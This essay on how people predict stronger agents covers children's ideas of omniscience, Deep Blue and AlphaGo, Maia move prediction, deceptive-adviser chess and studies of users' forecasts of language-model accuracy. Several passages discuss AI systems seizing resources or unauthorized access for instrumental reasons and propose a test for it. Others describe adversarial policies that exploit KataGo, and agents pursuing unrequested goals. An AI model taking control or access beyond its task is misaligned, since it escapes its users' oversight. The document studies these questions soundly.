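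Even the children who underrated Mr Smart were usually right about what the superhero would know. X-ray vision is ordinary sight with an obstacle removed, so a child who understands that people learn things by seeing can work out what it would reveal. Children have no similar human ability to reason from when knowledge doesn't come through the senses.

Understanding that someone knows everything takes much more than believing she can see into a box. *Approaching an Understanding of Omniscience from the Preschool Years to Early Adulthood* (Lane, Wellman and Evans, 2014) reports a study of 180 people from the age of three to their early twenties. Participants heard about a Ms Smart (Mr Smart for male participants) who "knows everything about everything", then compared her with a doctor, a mechanic, a chef and a pilot. For example, they judged whether the mechanic or Ms Smart knows more about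 how to fix a broken car.

Nearly everyone favoured Ms Smart outside the expert's field. Within it, the youngest children favoured the expert, older children up to the age of eleven or twelve chose each about equally often, and only the adults consistently chose Ms Smart.

Perhaps the children favoured the experts because they thought that a mechanic already knows everything about cars, so nobody could know more. About half of the youngest said such things about experts. In the second of the two studies, the interviewers corrected them each time, saying that the expert knows lots of things but not everything. Most then stopped saying it, and the youngest children still favoured the experts over Ms Smart.

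Children who found it easier to imagine improbable events, such as keeping a lion as a pet, credited Ms Smart with more kinds of knowledge. Among the older children, those who better understood that numbers never end tended to rank her above the experts, though this link narrowly missed statistical significance. Lane (2021), in *Constructing Ideas of the Supernatural*, argues that people build ideas of such minds from concepts they already have, and that some of these ideas become possible only in late childhood or adulthood. The adults in these experiments formed such ideas when they were asked directly and had time to think. The students who misremembered Uncomp had also passed a quiz about it.

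### When people fall back on the human case

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human motives, limits or ways of thinking to something that is not human. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and they know little else that applies, when they badly want to understand or predict the thing, and when they lack human company and look for it elsewhere.

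Their account fits the experiments on God fairly well. Students who were given written descriptions of the powers of Mog, Beebo and Swek could rely on those instead of human psychology, and they made few mistakes. The account also suggests that people will tend to anthropomorphize a more capable machine, because it is unfamiliar and they have good reason to want to predict it. Films can add to this tendency by supplying a ready-made robot character.

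But comparing a more capable agent to people can work. A patient who expects a surgeon to perform worse after a sleepless night is probably right, because he knows how lack of sleep affects people. The comparison may even work for some behaviour of a language model, since the model learned from text that people wrote. It is least reliable where nobody has checked whether the agent resembles people in the relevant way, yet a hunch based on it feels no different from an experienced nurse's hunch about a patient.

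### Four views of the machine

In a 2008 chapter on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people mistake the human range for the whole scale of intelligence, and Nick Bostrom later made the same argument. The gap between a slow learner and a great physicist looks enormous to us because we compare people mainly with other people. On a scale that also includes mice and possible machines, the two might be close together. Both writers also think that people project human motives onto machines, and so expect an AI system to be grateful or resentful when it may be neither.

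The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same charge against people who fear AI. He thinks they are projecting when they expect a very intelligent machine to want to dominate us. Evolution gave humans both intelligence and a taste for power, but a machine could be intelligent without wanting power.

Pinker is right that ambition doesn't follow from intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom agree. They disagree with him about whether a machine needs ambition to be dangerous. If nearly every goal requires resources, a system with no interest in power might still take control of things it could use. Pinker's point about projection doesn't address this argument. But the argument doesn't establish how much a particular system would take control of, since a program that needs a little more electricity wouldn't necessarily try to take over the whole grid.

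In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people also err in the other direction and think that human-like AI is closer than it is. She lists four fallacies:

- Success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence.
- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- A program that developers describe with words such as "read" or "understand" does what a person does when reading or understanding.
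- Intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on having a body.

Mitchell's view is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because people could overestimate how close machines are to human ability and also underestimate how far machines will surpass it once they reach it. The experiments on God and Uncomp support only part of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom claim. The students attributed human limits of attention and movement to greater minds, but Barrett and Keil did not test whether they also attributed human motives to them. A belief that comes from projection may still be true, so neither side can refute the other by explaining why it holds its view.

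Researchers can test some of these claims. If the human range is narrow, a program should pass quickly from the level of a weak player to that of a champion, and observers who judged it by its weak period should be surprised. The time this takes also depends on how fast the program improves. A program that gains 50 rating points a year takes 36 years to climb from 1,000 to 2,800, and one that gains 600 a year takes three.

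To test motives, researchers could give a system a task unrelated to power and vary whether extra access would help with it. If the system takes unauthorized access only when doing so helps, that fits the argument about resources. If it never takes such access, even when doing so would help, that favours Pinker, at least for that system. If it takes the access whether or not it helps, there is some other cause, possibly imitation of the people and machines in its training text.

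Mitchell's second fallacy implies that an AI's scores on tasks people find hard will be a poor guide to its performance on tasks they find easy. The 2025 models that solved graduate-level problems but had trouble counting objects in a picture fit this prediction, though later models may not have the same gap. Her broader claim, that AI is harder than people think, is difficult to test unless someone turns it into a forecast about a specific task and year. The same is true of the claim that machines will some day leave us far behind.

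## What chess and Go players foresaw of programs that beat them

Programs now play chess and Go far better than people. Players, commentators and programmers recorded some of their expectations as this happened, and researchers have since compared millions of human moves with those of much stronger programs.

### A match that could have gone either way

The people who built Deep Blue started as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, where they made the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. IBM hired them in 1989 to build one that could beat the world champion, which took them eight years. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, team member Murray Campbell recalls that they had expected to need a few years, while other researchers had thought it would take decades.

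Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had good reason to expect to win. He won both games against an earlier machine by Deep Blue's developers in 1989, and he beat Deep Blue in 1996, losing only one game of six. In IBM's history of Deep Blue, C. J. Tan of IBM says Kasparov prepared for the 1997 rematch as he would for a computer, but the team had programmed Deep Blue to play like a grandmaster. Tan was on the winning side, so his account is rather weak evidence of what Kasparov expected.

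By the rematch, the team had roughly doubled the machine's speed and added many chess patterns for it to recognise. It examined 100 to 200 million positions per second and usually looked six to eight moves ahead for each side. Campbell was confident it was much better than the 1996 version, but he thought a drawn match was the most likely result. He went into the last game expecting a draw and another rematch. Deep Blue won that game, and the match by 3½ to 2½.

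Campbell's forecast was reasonable. People can predict a result confidently only when they know one side is much stronger. When two opponents are about equal, knowing how one of them works doesn't help much. The club player can therefore predict the result of her game against Stockfish better than Deep Blue's programmer could predict the result against Kasparov.

### A rook move that may have been random

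The best-known story about the match is about a rook move that Deep Blue made near the end of the first game. According to Chess Daily News, Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver fifteen years later that the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. Silver argued that Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. Kasparov won the first game but none of the other five.

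The claim that the move was random rests on Campbell's memory, but he was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault. How Kasparov interpreted the move is less certain. The journalist Klint Finley writes that Kasparov and many others found it too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a human had intervened. But people who retell the story seem to have merged two different moves. Finley notes that some place the move at the end of the first game and others at the beginning of the second. He also quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired a move that defended "while ahead". Seirawan can hardly have meant the rook move, because the game record in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows that Deep Blue lost one move later.

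The claim that the fault decided the match is the weakest part of the account. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats it as speculation, and Andy Boyd of the University of Houston thinks the move affected Kasparov but that nobody will ever fully understand how. IBM released Deep Blue's detailed logs only after retiring the machine, and people who analysed them found that it had made several big mistakes.

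If Kasparov did think the rook move was deep, his reasoning was sound in general. An unexpected move from a strong program is usually better than it looks, because the program chose it over every alternative. This time Deep Blue had not compared the alternatives, so for one move Kasparov was in effect playing the imaginary RandomBlue. He could not have known this from the move alone, but he might have given more weight to the fact that Deep Blue was losing and the move did not help.

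### Before and after move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. In 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the professional Fan Hui. Scientific American quotes an observer of those games who said that most Go software plays many sensible moves and then suddenly blunders, but that he couldn't tell AlphaGo from the human. Even so, when Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation heard that a computer would challenge Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, she was "really shocked". Lee Sedol lost the first game in March 2016 and told reporters he was in shock, according to Chouard's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*.

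These reactions suggest that leading Go players had underestimated AlphaGo. The win over Fan Hui had set only a lower limit on its strength, since a much stronger program would have beaten him too. Forecasting the outcome is easy once people know which side is more capable, but here they learned that only from the match itself. AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee played a move that many professionals called "divine", AlphaGo made mistakes, and Lee won. AlphaGo won the fifth, for a final score of 4–1.

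The program's most famous move was move 37 of the second game, a stone on the fifth row from the edge. Human tradition strongly discourages playing there so early. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) also reports that several of the program's moves in that game surprised them. Bailey writes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that after their initial shock the commentators called the move "beautiful" and "creative", and that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply.

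AlphaGo used a neural network trained on human experts' games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. Envisioning gives its estimate for move 37 as about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway, because it also searched ahead and had learned from games against itself. The people watching had not predicted that it would.

The estimate is weak evidence of how good the move was. About 325 points were still empty when AlphaGo played it. If 300 of them each had a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen by a human, a human would play one of those 300 about 3 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them would be bad moves. So the commentators' first reaction was a reasonable judgment of the move by itself. But AlphaGo had beaten Lee the day before, which gave them more reason to trust the move. It is unclear how much they were later impressed because they understood the move and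 how much because AlphaGo won the game.

### Predicting stronger players' moves

The Maia chess project gives a rough idea of how often a weaker player could predict a stronger one's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine neural networks trained to predict the moves people play rather than the best moves. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between people in one rating band, and the bands ran from around 1100 to around 1900. The networks don't search ahead, because searching made their predictions worse. The tests excluded opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players who were nearly out of time.

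Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later compared three of these networks with the engine Stockfish, which they limited to searching 15 steps deep. The table gives the percentage of moves that each one predicted correctly:

| Predictor | Players up to 1600 | Players 1600–2000 | Players over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
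| Stockfish | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |

The network trained on much weaker players correctly predicted 45.9 per cent of the moves made by players rated over 2000, compared with 53.2 per cent for the network trained on players near that level. The first network still did slightly better than Stockfish, which plays far better chess than anyone in the test. Knowing the best move is evidently of limited use for predicting people, who often play something else.

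Even a perfect predictor would fall far short of 100 per cent because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 is right 57.1 per cent of the time, on a different set of games. All the networks do better where one move is clearly best, such as a simple recapture.

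A correct guess also doesn't show how much probability the network gave to the move. Tang and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. For players rated over 2000, perplexity was 6.0 for the weaker network, Maia 1100, and 4.9 for the stronger one, Maia 1900.

These figures are only a proxy for human forecasts and could be too high or too low. Maia 1100 predicts the move that a player rated 1100 would make herself. If she knew that her opponent was stronger, she might predict his moves better than the network does, for example by expecting him to avoid a trap that she would fall into.

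But the network also has the advantage of summarising many players. Suppose 40 per cent of weak players would find the best move in some position, and the rest would split evenly among six mistakes. The network would pick the best move, because it is the most common choice. A weak player who assumed that her opponent would play as she does would pick it only 40 per cent of the time.

The stronger players in this test were also human, and fairly ordinary, since about one Lichess player in ten is rated above 2000. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the networks with engines. Maia 1100 picked the same move as Stockfish in 42 per cent of positions, and the same move as the strongest tested version of Leela, another engine, in 57 per cent. Maia's design comes from Leela's, which may explain part of the difference. Maia 1900 matched the two engines only slightly more often, in 46 and 63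 per cent of positions.

Stockfish and Leela chose the same move in only 47 per cent of positions. Two very strong players can both play well and still choose differently, because many positions have several good moves. So if the club player fails to predict half of Stockfish's moves, some of those failures come from choices between good moves that another engine couldn't predict either.

### Learning from the programs afterwards

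Professional Go players have had several years to study programs that beat them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers scored each move with KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any person. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after her move and after the move KataGo would have made. A move as good as KataGo's scored 100 points, and a worse move lost a point for each percentage point by which it lowered the chance of winning compared with KataGo's.

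The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked at the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen before in the study's records. Before the programs arrived, these new moves scored 0.61 of a point lower than other moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

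The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves still improved.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21 practically every game has reached a position that nobody could have memorised.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations.
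- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if the programs had played them before 2016. Human players still produced new sequences earlier than before.

Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't establish what caused the improvement. Using KataGo to score the players is also a slight problem. Professionals who practise with programs like KataGo may pick up its preferences, which would raise their scores even where those preferences are no better than the old human ones. This probably accounts for only a small part of the result, because KataGo is so much stronger than the professionals. A bigger limitation is that Shin and colleagues measured only how well people played, and someone can play better without being able to predict or explain the program's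 moves.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns linked to its plans, and kept those that appeared in its own games but not in human games. They then dropped any idea that another AI system couldn't learn to use from examples, and chose chess positions that illustrated the remaining ones.

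In one of these positions, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

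This supports the view that people can learn ideas they would not have found on their own. But the experiment had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also selected ideas that another system had been able to learn, so the experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The players were also among the best in the world, and a club player might learn very little from the same examples.

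### Advisers who may be lying

*Deception Chess* describes an informal game in which members of the online forum LessWrong tested whether a weak player could benefit from stronger players' advice without knowing whom to believe. Alex, rated roughly 800 to 900 on the American scale, played a computer that the organiser put at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers, rated up to about 1600, discussed every move with him. One wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose, but Alex didn't know which was which.

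Alex won. His expected score without help against an opponent rated 400 points higher would have been about 0.09, so the advice probably improved his play. However, the computer also gave away pawns and made other simple mistakes. Alex said his advisers suggested many moves he recognised as good but would not otherwise have considered. He found it much easier to compare moves than to come up with them.

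But Alex was wrong about whom to trust. At the end he thought it 70 per cent likely that Aphyer, one of the two liars, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to build trust with almost entirely good advice and betray Alex later, but the game ended first. When the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, Aphyer tried to discredit it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. The players checked with an engine afterwards and found that the worry was correct and that Aphyer had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later, the honest adviser recommended a pawn advance that would have simplified the game into an easy win, but Alex refused because it looked so suspicious.

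The second game, unlike the first, ended in a loss. Max, who was new to chess, had advisers rated around 1900. He was sure that one of them was lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he named the second with 90 per cent confidence. But when a liar recommended capturing a certain rook and the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible mistake, Max was running out of time and took the rook. He also had trouble with chess notation, and the honest adviser could not explain lines longer than a move or two to him.

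The organiser never got beyond these two games, so they can't show how often weak players choose well. They do show that a player can recognise good advice without recognising which adviser is honest. Alex could play well because the liars had to recommend good moves to seem trustworthy. This would protect him much less if a single bad move could lose everything, since a liar could give good advice until then.

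### Strange moves that lose

A Go player who decided after move 37 to trust any odd move by a superhuman program would sometimes be wrong, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best humans.

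The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo with a trick: it gets the program to form a large group of stones in a loop, then surrounds the group. KataGo fails to prevent the capture of the whole group, though people can easily see the danger. Searching further ahead helped somewhat, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts have learned the trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

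KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings could not have predicted this, because the formula places all players on a single scale. If KataGo is far above the amateurs and the amateurs are above the adversary, KataGo should beat the adversary practically every time.

The adversary's success is consistent with Vinge's principle. The adversary had access to KataGo's network, like a club player with her own copy of Stockfish, so it could predict the stronger program's replies without finding them by itself. It used these predictions to look for positions in which KataGo replied badly, rather than to copy KataGo's moves.

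KataGo's developer then trained the program on games of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new adversary that used a similar trick and won 65 per cent of its games against the improved version. The developer added more of these positions to the training, and the researchers found another looping attack that worked. A different adversary gets KataGo to make a move that gives away two stones for nothing. The extra training seems to have made attacks harder to find, but it has not removed the weakness.

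KataGo therefore isn't instrumentally efficient even relative to amateurs, because in these positions they can see a better move than the one it plays. But Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a program specifically to look for it, and such positions are rare when nobody is trying to create them, so an odd move by KataGo in an ordinary game is still probably a good one. The exception is when KataGo lets an opponent surround a large loop of its stones, and there an amateur should trust her own judgment over the program's.

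### What is different outside games

Campbell described chess as a well-defined problem in which the rules, moves and goal are clear. The commentators hadn't expected move 37, but they could see at once where the stone was. By contrast, someone watching an AI agent work on a company's computers may not notice a step when it happens.

A program's goal in a game is also certain. When AlphaGo made its strange move, the commentators only had to decide whether it was brilliant or mistaken, because nobody doubted that the program was trying to win. If an AI agent deletes a folder, its user must also consider that it may be pursuing something she didn't ask for. The deception games introduce some of this doubt into chess, and Alex judged wrongly even with only three advisers and two possible motives.

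Finally, games produce results quickly. Lee could revise his opinion of AlphaGo after one game, and Wang and colleagues could count more than a thousand wins and losses against KataGo. Researchers on chess and Go can also score decisions with a program much stronger than the people they study. Shin and colleagues could score 5.8 million professional decisions because KataGo could find a better move in most of them. Such programs hardly exist in other fields, and nobody can score a surgeon's decisions or a government's policies this way.

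## How well people predict where AI systems succeed and fail

Stockfish only plays chess, so a club player knows what to expect of it. Someone who uses a large language model has to work out what it is good at from the answers she has already seen. She may trust it with a contract because it explained her tax form well, or stop using it for anything because it miscounted the letters in a word.

Predicting what a model of known ability will get right is a different problem from predicting how able the next model will be. A teacher may know that a pupil will score 80 per cent in an exam without knowing which questions he will miss. Even if she knows his weak spots, she may have no idea how good he will be in two years.

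### Inferring from one answer to another

The *human generalization function* is the way people infer, from a few answers an AI system gave, where else it will be right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the term and measured the function in an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used tests for language models, including tasks on chemistry, law and tracking players as they swap positions in a football match.

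Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such examples. In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions had left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change them, and mostly used those. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT picked the right one 81 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a formula based only on whether the AI system had answered correctly was right 60 per cent of the time, so people's inferences do follow patterns. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

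These inferences can fail even when two questions look almost the same. People who saw a correct answer to one football puzzle became more confident about another with very similar wording, but Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved only the first.

### When the better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable model serves its user worse. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B also answers every arithmetic question, and can do calculus with several variables, but fails at the simpler calculus with one variable. A user who understands A's limits gives it only arithmetic. If she sees B solve advanced calculus, she will probably assume that it can do all three. With ten questions of each kind, she gets:

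model A: 10 right, 0 wrong

model B: 20 right, 10 wrong

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful to her. If it does three times as much harm, model A is worth 10 points to her and model B is worth minus 10, even though B can answer everything A can.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well people's expectations matched each model's right and wrong answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. They then made each wrong answer count 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who would use a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of its answer. GPT-4 now scored lowest, at 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that the largest models can make people overconfident.

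The evidence for this reversal is rather weak. The two scores are close, and GPT-4 still came first when the threshold was 90 per cent. The comparison used BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The score also covers every question, including those that such a cautious person would never give to a model. Participants had seen only one answer each time, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse for its user, but it is uncertain whether GPT-4 did.

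### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people *project human difficulty* onto AI systems, meaning that they assume whatever is hard for people is hard for the system too. This works well when the agent is a person. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics:

strong pupil: solves 98 per cent of easy problems and 70 per cent of hard ones

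weak pupil: solves 80 per cent of easy problems and 20 per cent of hard ones

Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong pupil fails 2 per cent of easy problems and 30 per cent of hard ones, while a weak pupil fails 20 per cent of easy problems and 80 per cent of hard ones. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the probability that he is strong falls from 50 per cent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 per cent. If he fails a hard one, it falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.80), or about 27 per cent. Now suppose an AI system is also equally likely to be strong or weak, but fails one problem in ten if it is strong and four in ten if it is weak, however hard people find them. Any failure should then lower the probability that it is strong to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40), or 20 per cent. Someone who judges the system like a pupil will be too harsh after it fails an easy problem and too lenient after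 it fails a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how well people predict ChatGPT's performance on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults solved 67 per cent of the problems on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Other participants then earned money for accurately predicting how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate estimates would have fallen by 10 points for a person and almost nothing for ChatGPT. Participants evidently realised that human difficulty matters less for ChatGPT, but they still overestimated how much it mattered on these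 problems. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a problem that people find easy than when it failed one that people find hard.

Practice doesn't always correct this mistake. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and learned each time whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard ones. For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. In this group, 34 per cent ended up choosing the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw it as a plain "black box".

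This error makes a fairly small difference to how many problems get solved. On ten problems of each kind, the best plan solves 14.4 on average, and using the AI for everything solves 13.2. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make the error likely, so their percentages don't show how common it is elsewhere.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction among 905 current and expecting parents who saw useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to put the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. A person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the more human kind of mistake, 49 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw stranger mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux regard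 this difference as an error, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange mistake is no sign that the rest are bad. A strange mistake may even do less harm, because parents can easily spot it.

### Do people and models find the same things hard?

If models usually failed where people do, people's habit of predicting models' failures from what humans find hard would be sensible. Dreyfuss and Raux found no link between human difficulty and model failure, but they tested one model from 2023 on one kind of problem. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) covers several families of models and reports that questions people find easy are also easier for the models. But even the larger models, with more training to follow instructions, made some errors in every range of easy questions. A user can therefore expect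 fewer mistakes on easy questions but still has to check for them. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of errors on easy questions from models too recent for their study, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that such errors persisted but not how often they occurred.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed results on whether AI systems have trouble with the same things people find hard. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments did better on questions that people had rated as easier. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that larger models are more like people in which of seven sentence structures they find hard. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many results on models that mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable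 link between how well human markers agreed and how well the models did. The paper's explanation is that people disagree when a question or marking scheme is unclear, while models have trouble with things like children's spelling.

Word puzzles that are hard for people can be hard for models too, but there are exceptions in both directions. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares model and human answers to Dutch puzzles, each attempted by three people. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8 per cent of the puzzles that all three people got right and 17.8 per cent of those that all three got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed the words "loll" and "illicit" 98 per cent of the time, though more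 than 80 per cent of people found them.

People and models probably share some sources of difficulty, such as rare knowledge, but not others, such as doubled letters. How hard a question is for people therefore helps predict how hard it is for a model only when the shared sources matter most, and a user may not know whether they do for her question. Skills that go together in people can also be separate in models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites evidence that a model may define a concept such as metaphor correctly and still fail to recognise examples of it, which few people would expect.

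When a stronger model handles a request correctly, people can more safely infer that it will handle a slightly different version too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how often models followed instructions about the number of words, and how often they did so reliably across slightly different versions of the same request. GPT-5 scored 96 per cent on the first measure and 88 per cent on the second, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83 and 40 per cent. Someone who sees GPT-5 follow such an instruction once can therefore be fairly confident that it will follow a reworded one, but would often be wrong to assume this of Qwen3-32B.

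### Users' confidence and models' accuracy

Users can also judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 122 people questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the exam questions themselves.

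In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer a higher probability of being correct only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore contained information about their own errors that people couldn't get from the explanations.

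Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were uncertain about. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent right and PaLM 2 got 50 per cent, so participants used to a more accurate chatbot would have expected too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

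In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether the answers were right. But they didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

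Models do not reliably predict their own success either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated how many they would solve, though most predicted which ones better than chance. A model's internal activity may be a better predictor than its stated confidence. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a way to predict from this activity, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. Difficulty measured this way differs systematically from what people find difficult, so a warning based on it could alert users to errors they would not expect.

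### Forecasting the next model's scores

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how capable future AI systems would be. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at predicting events. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

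In a comment below the article, a reader points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A system that solves 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation, though it becomes more likely when many models take the test and only the best score counts. The forecast for 2026 was too low either way, but it is less clear how far the experts had underestimated the systems' ability. The institute's earlier work supports its conclusion, since experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests.

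A different group of 421 people did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines their forecasts for the end of 2025. The table's starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
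| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They predicted scores a year ahead about as accurately as those who expected this later, so we can't use that accuracy to decide whose long-range forecast to believe.

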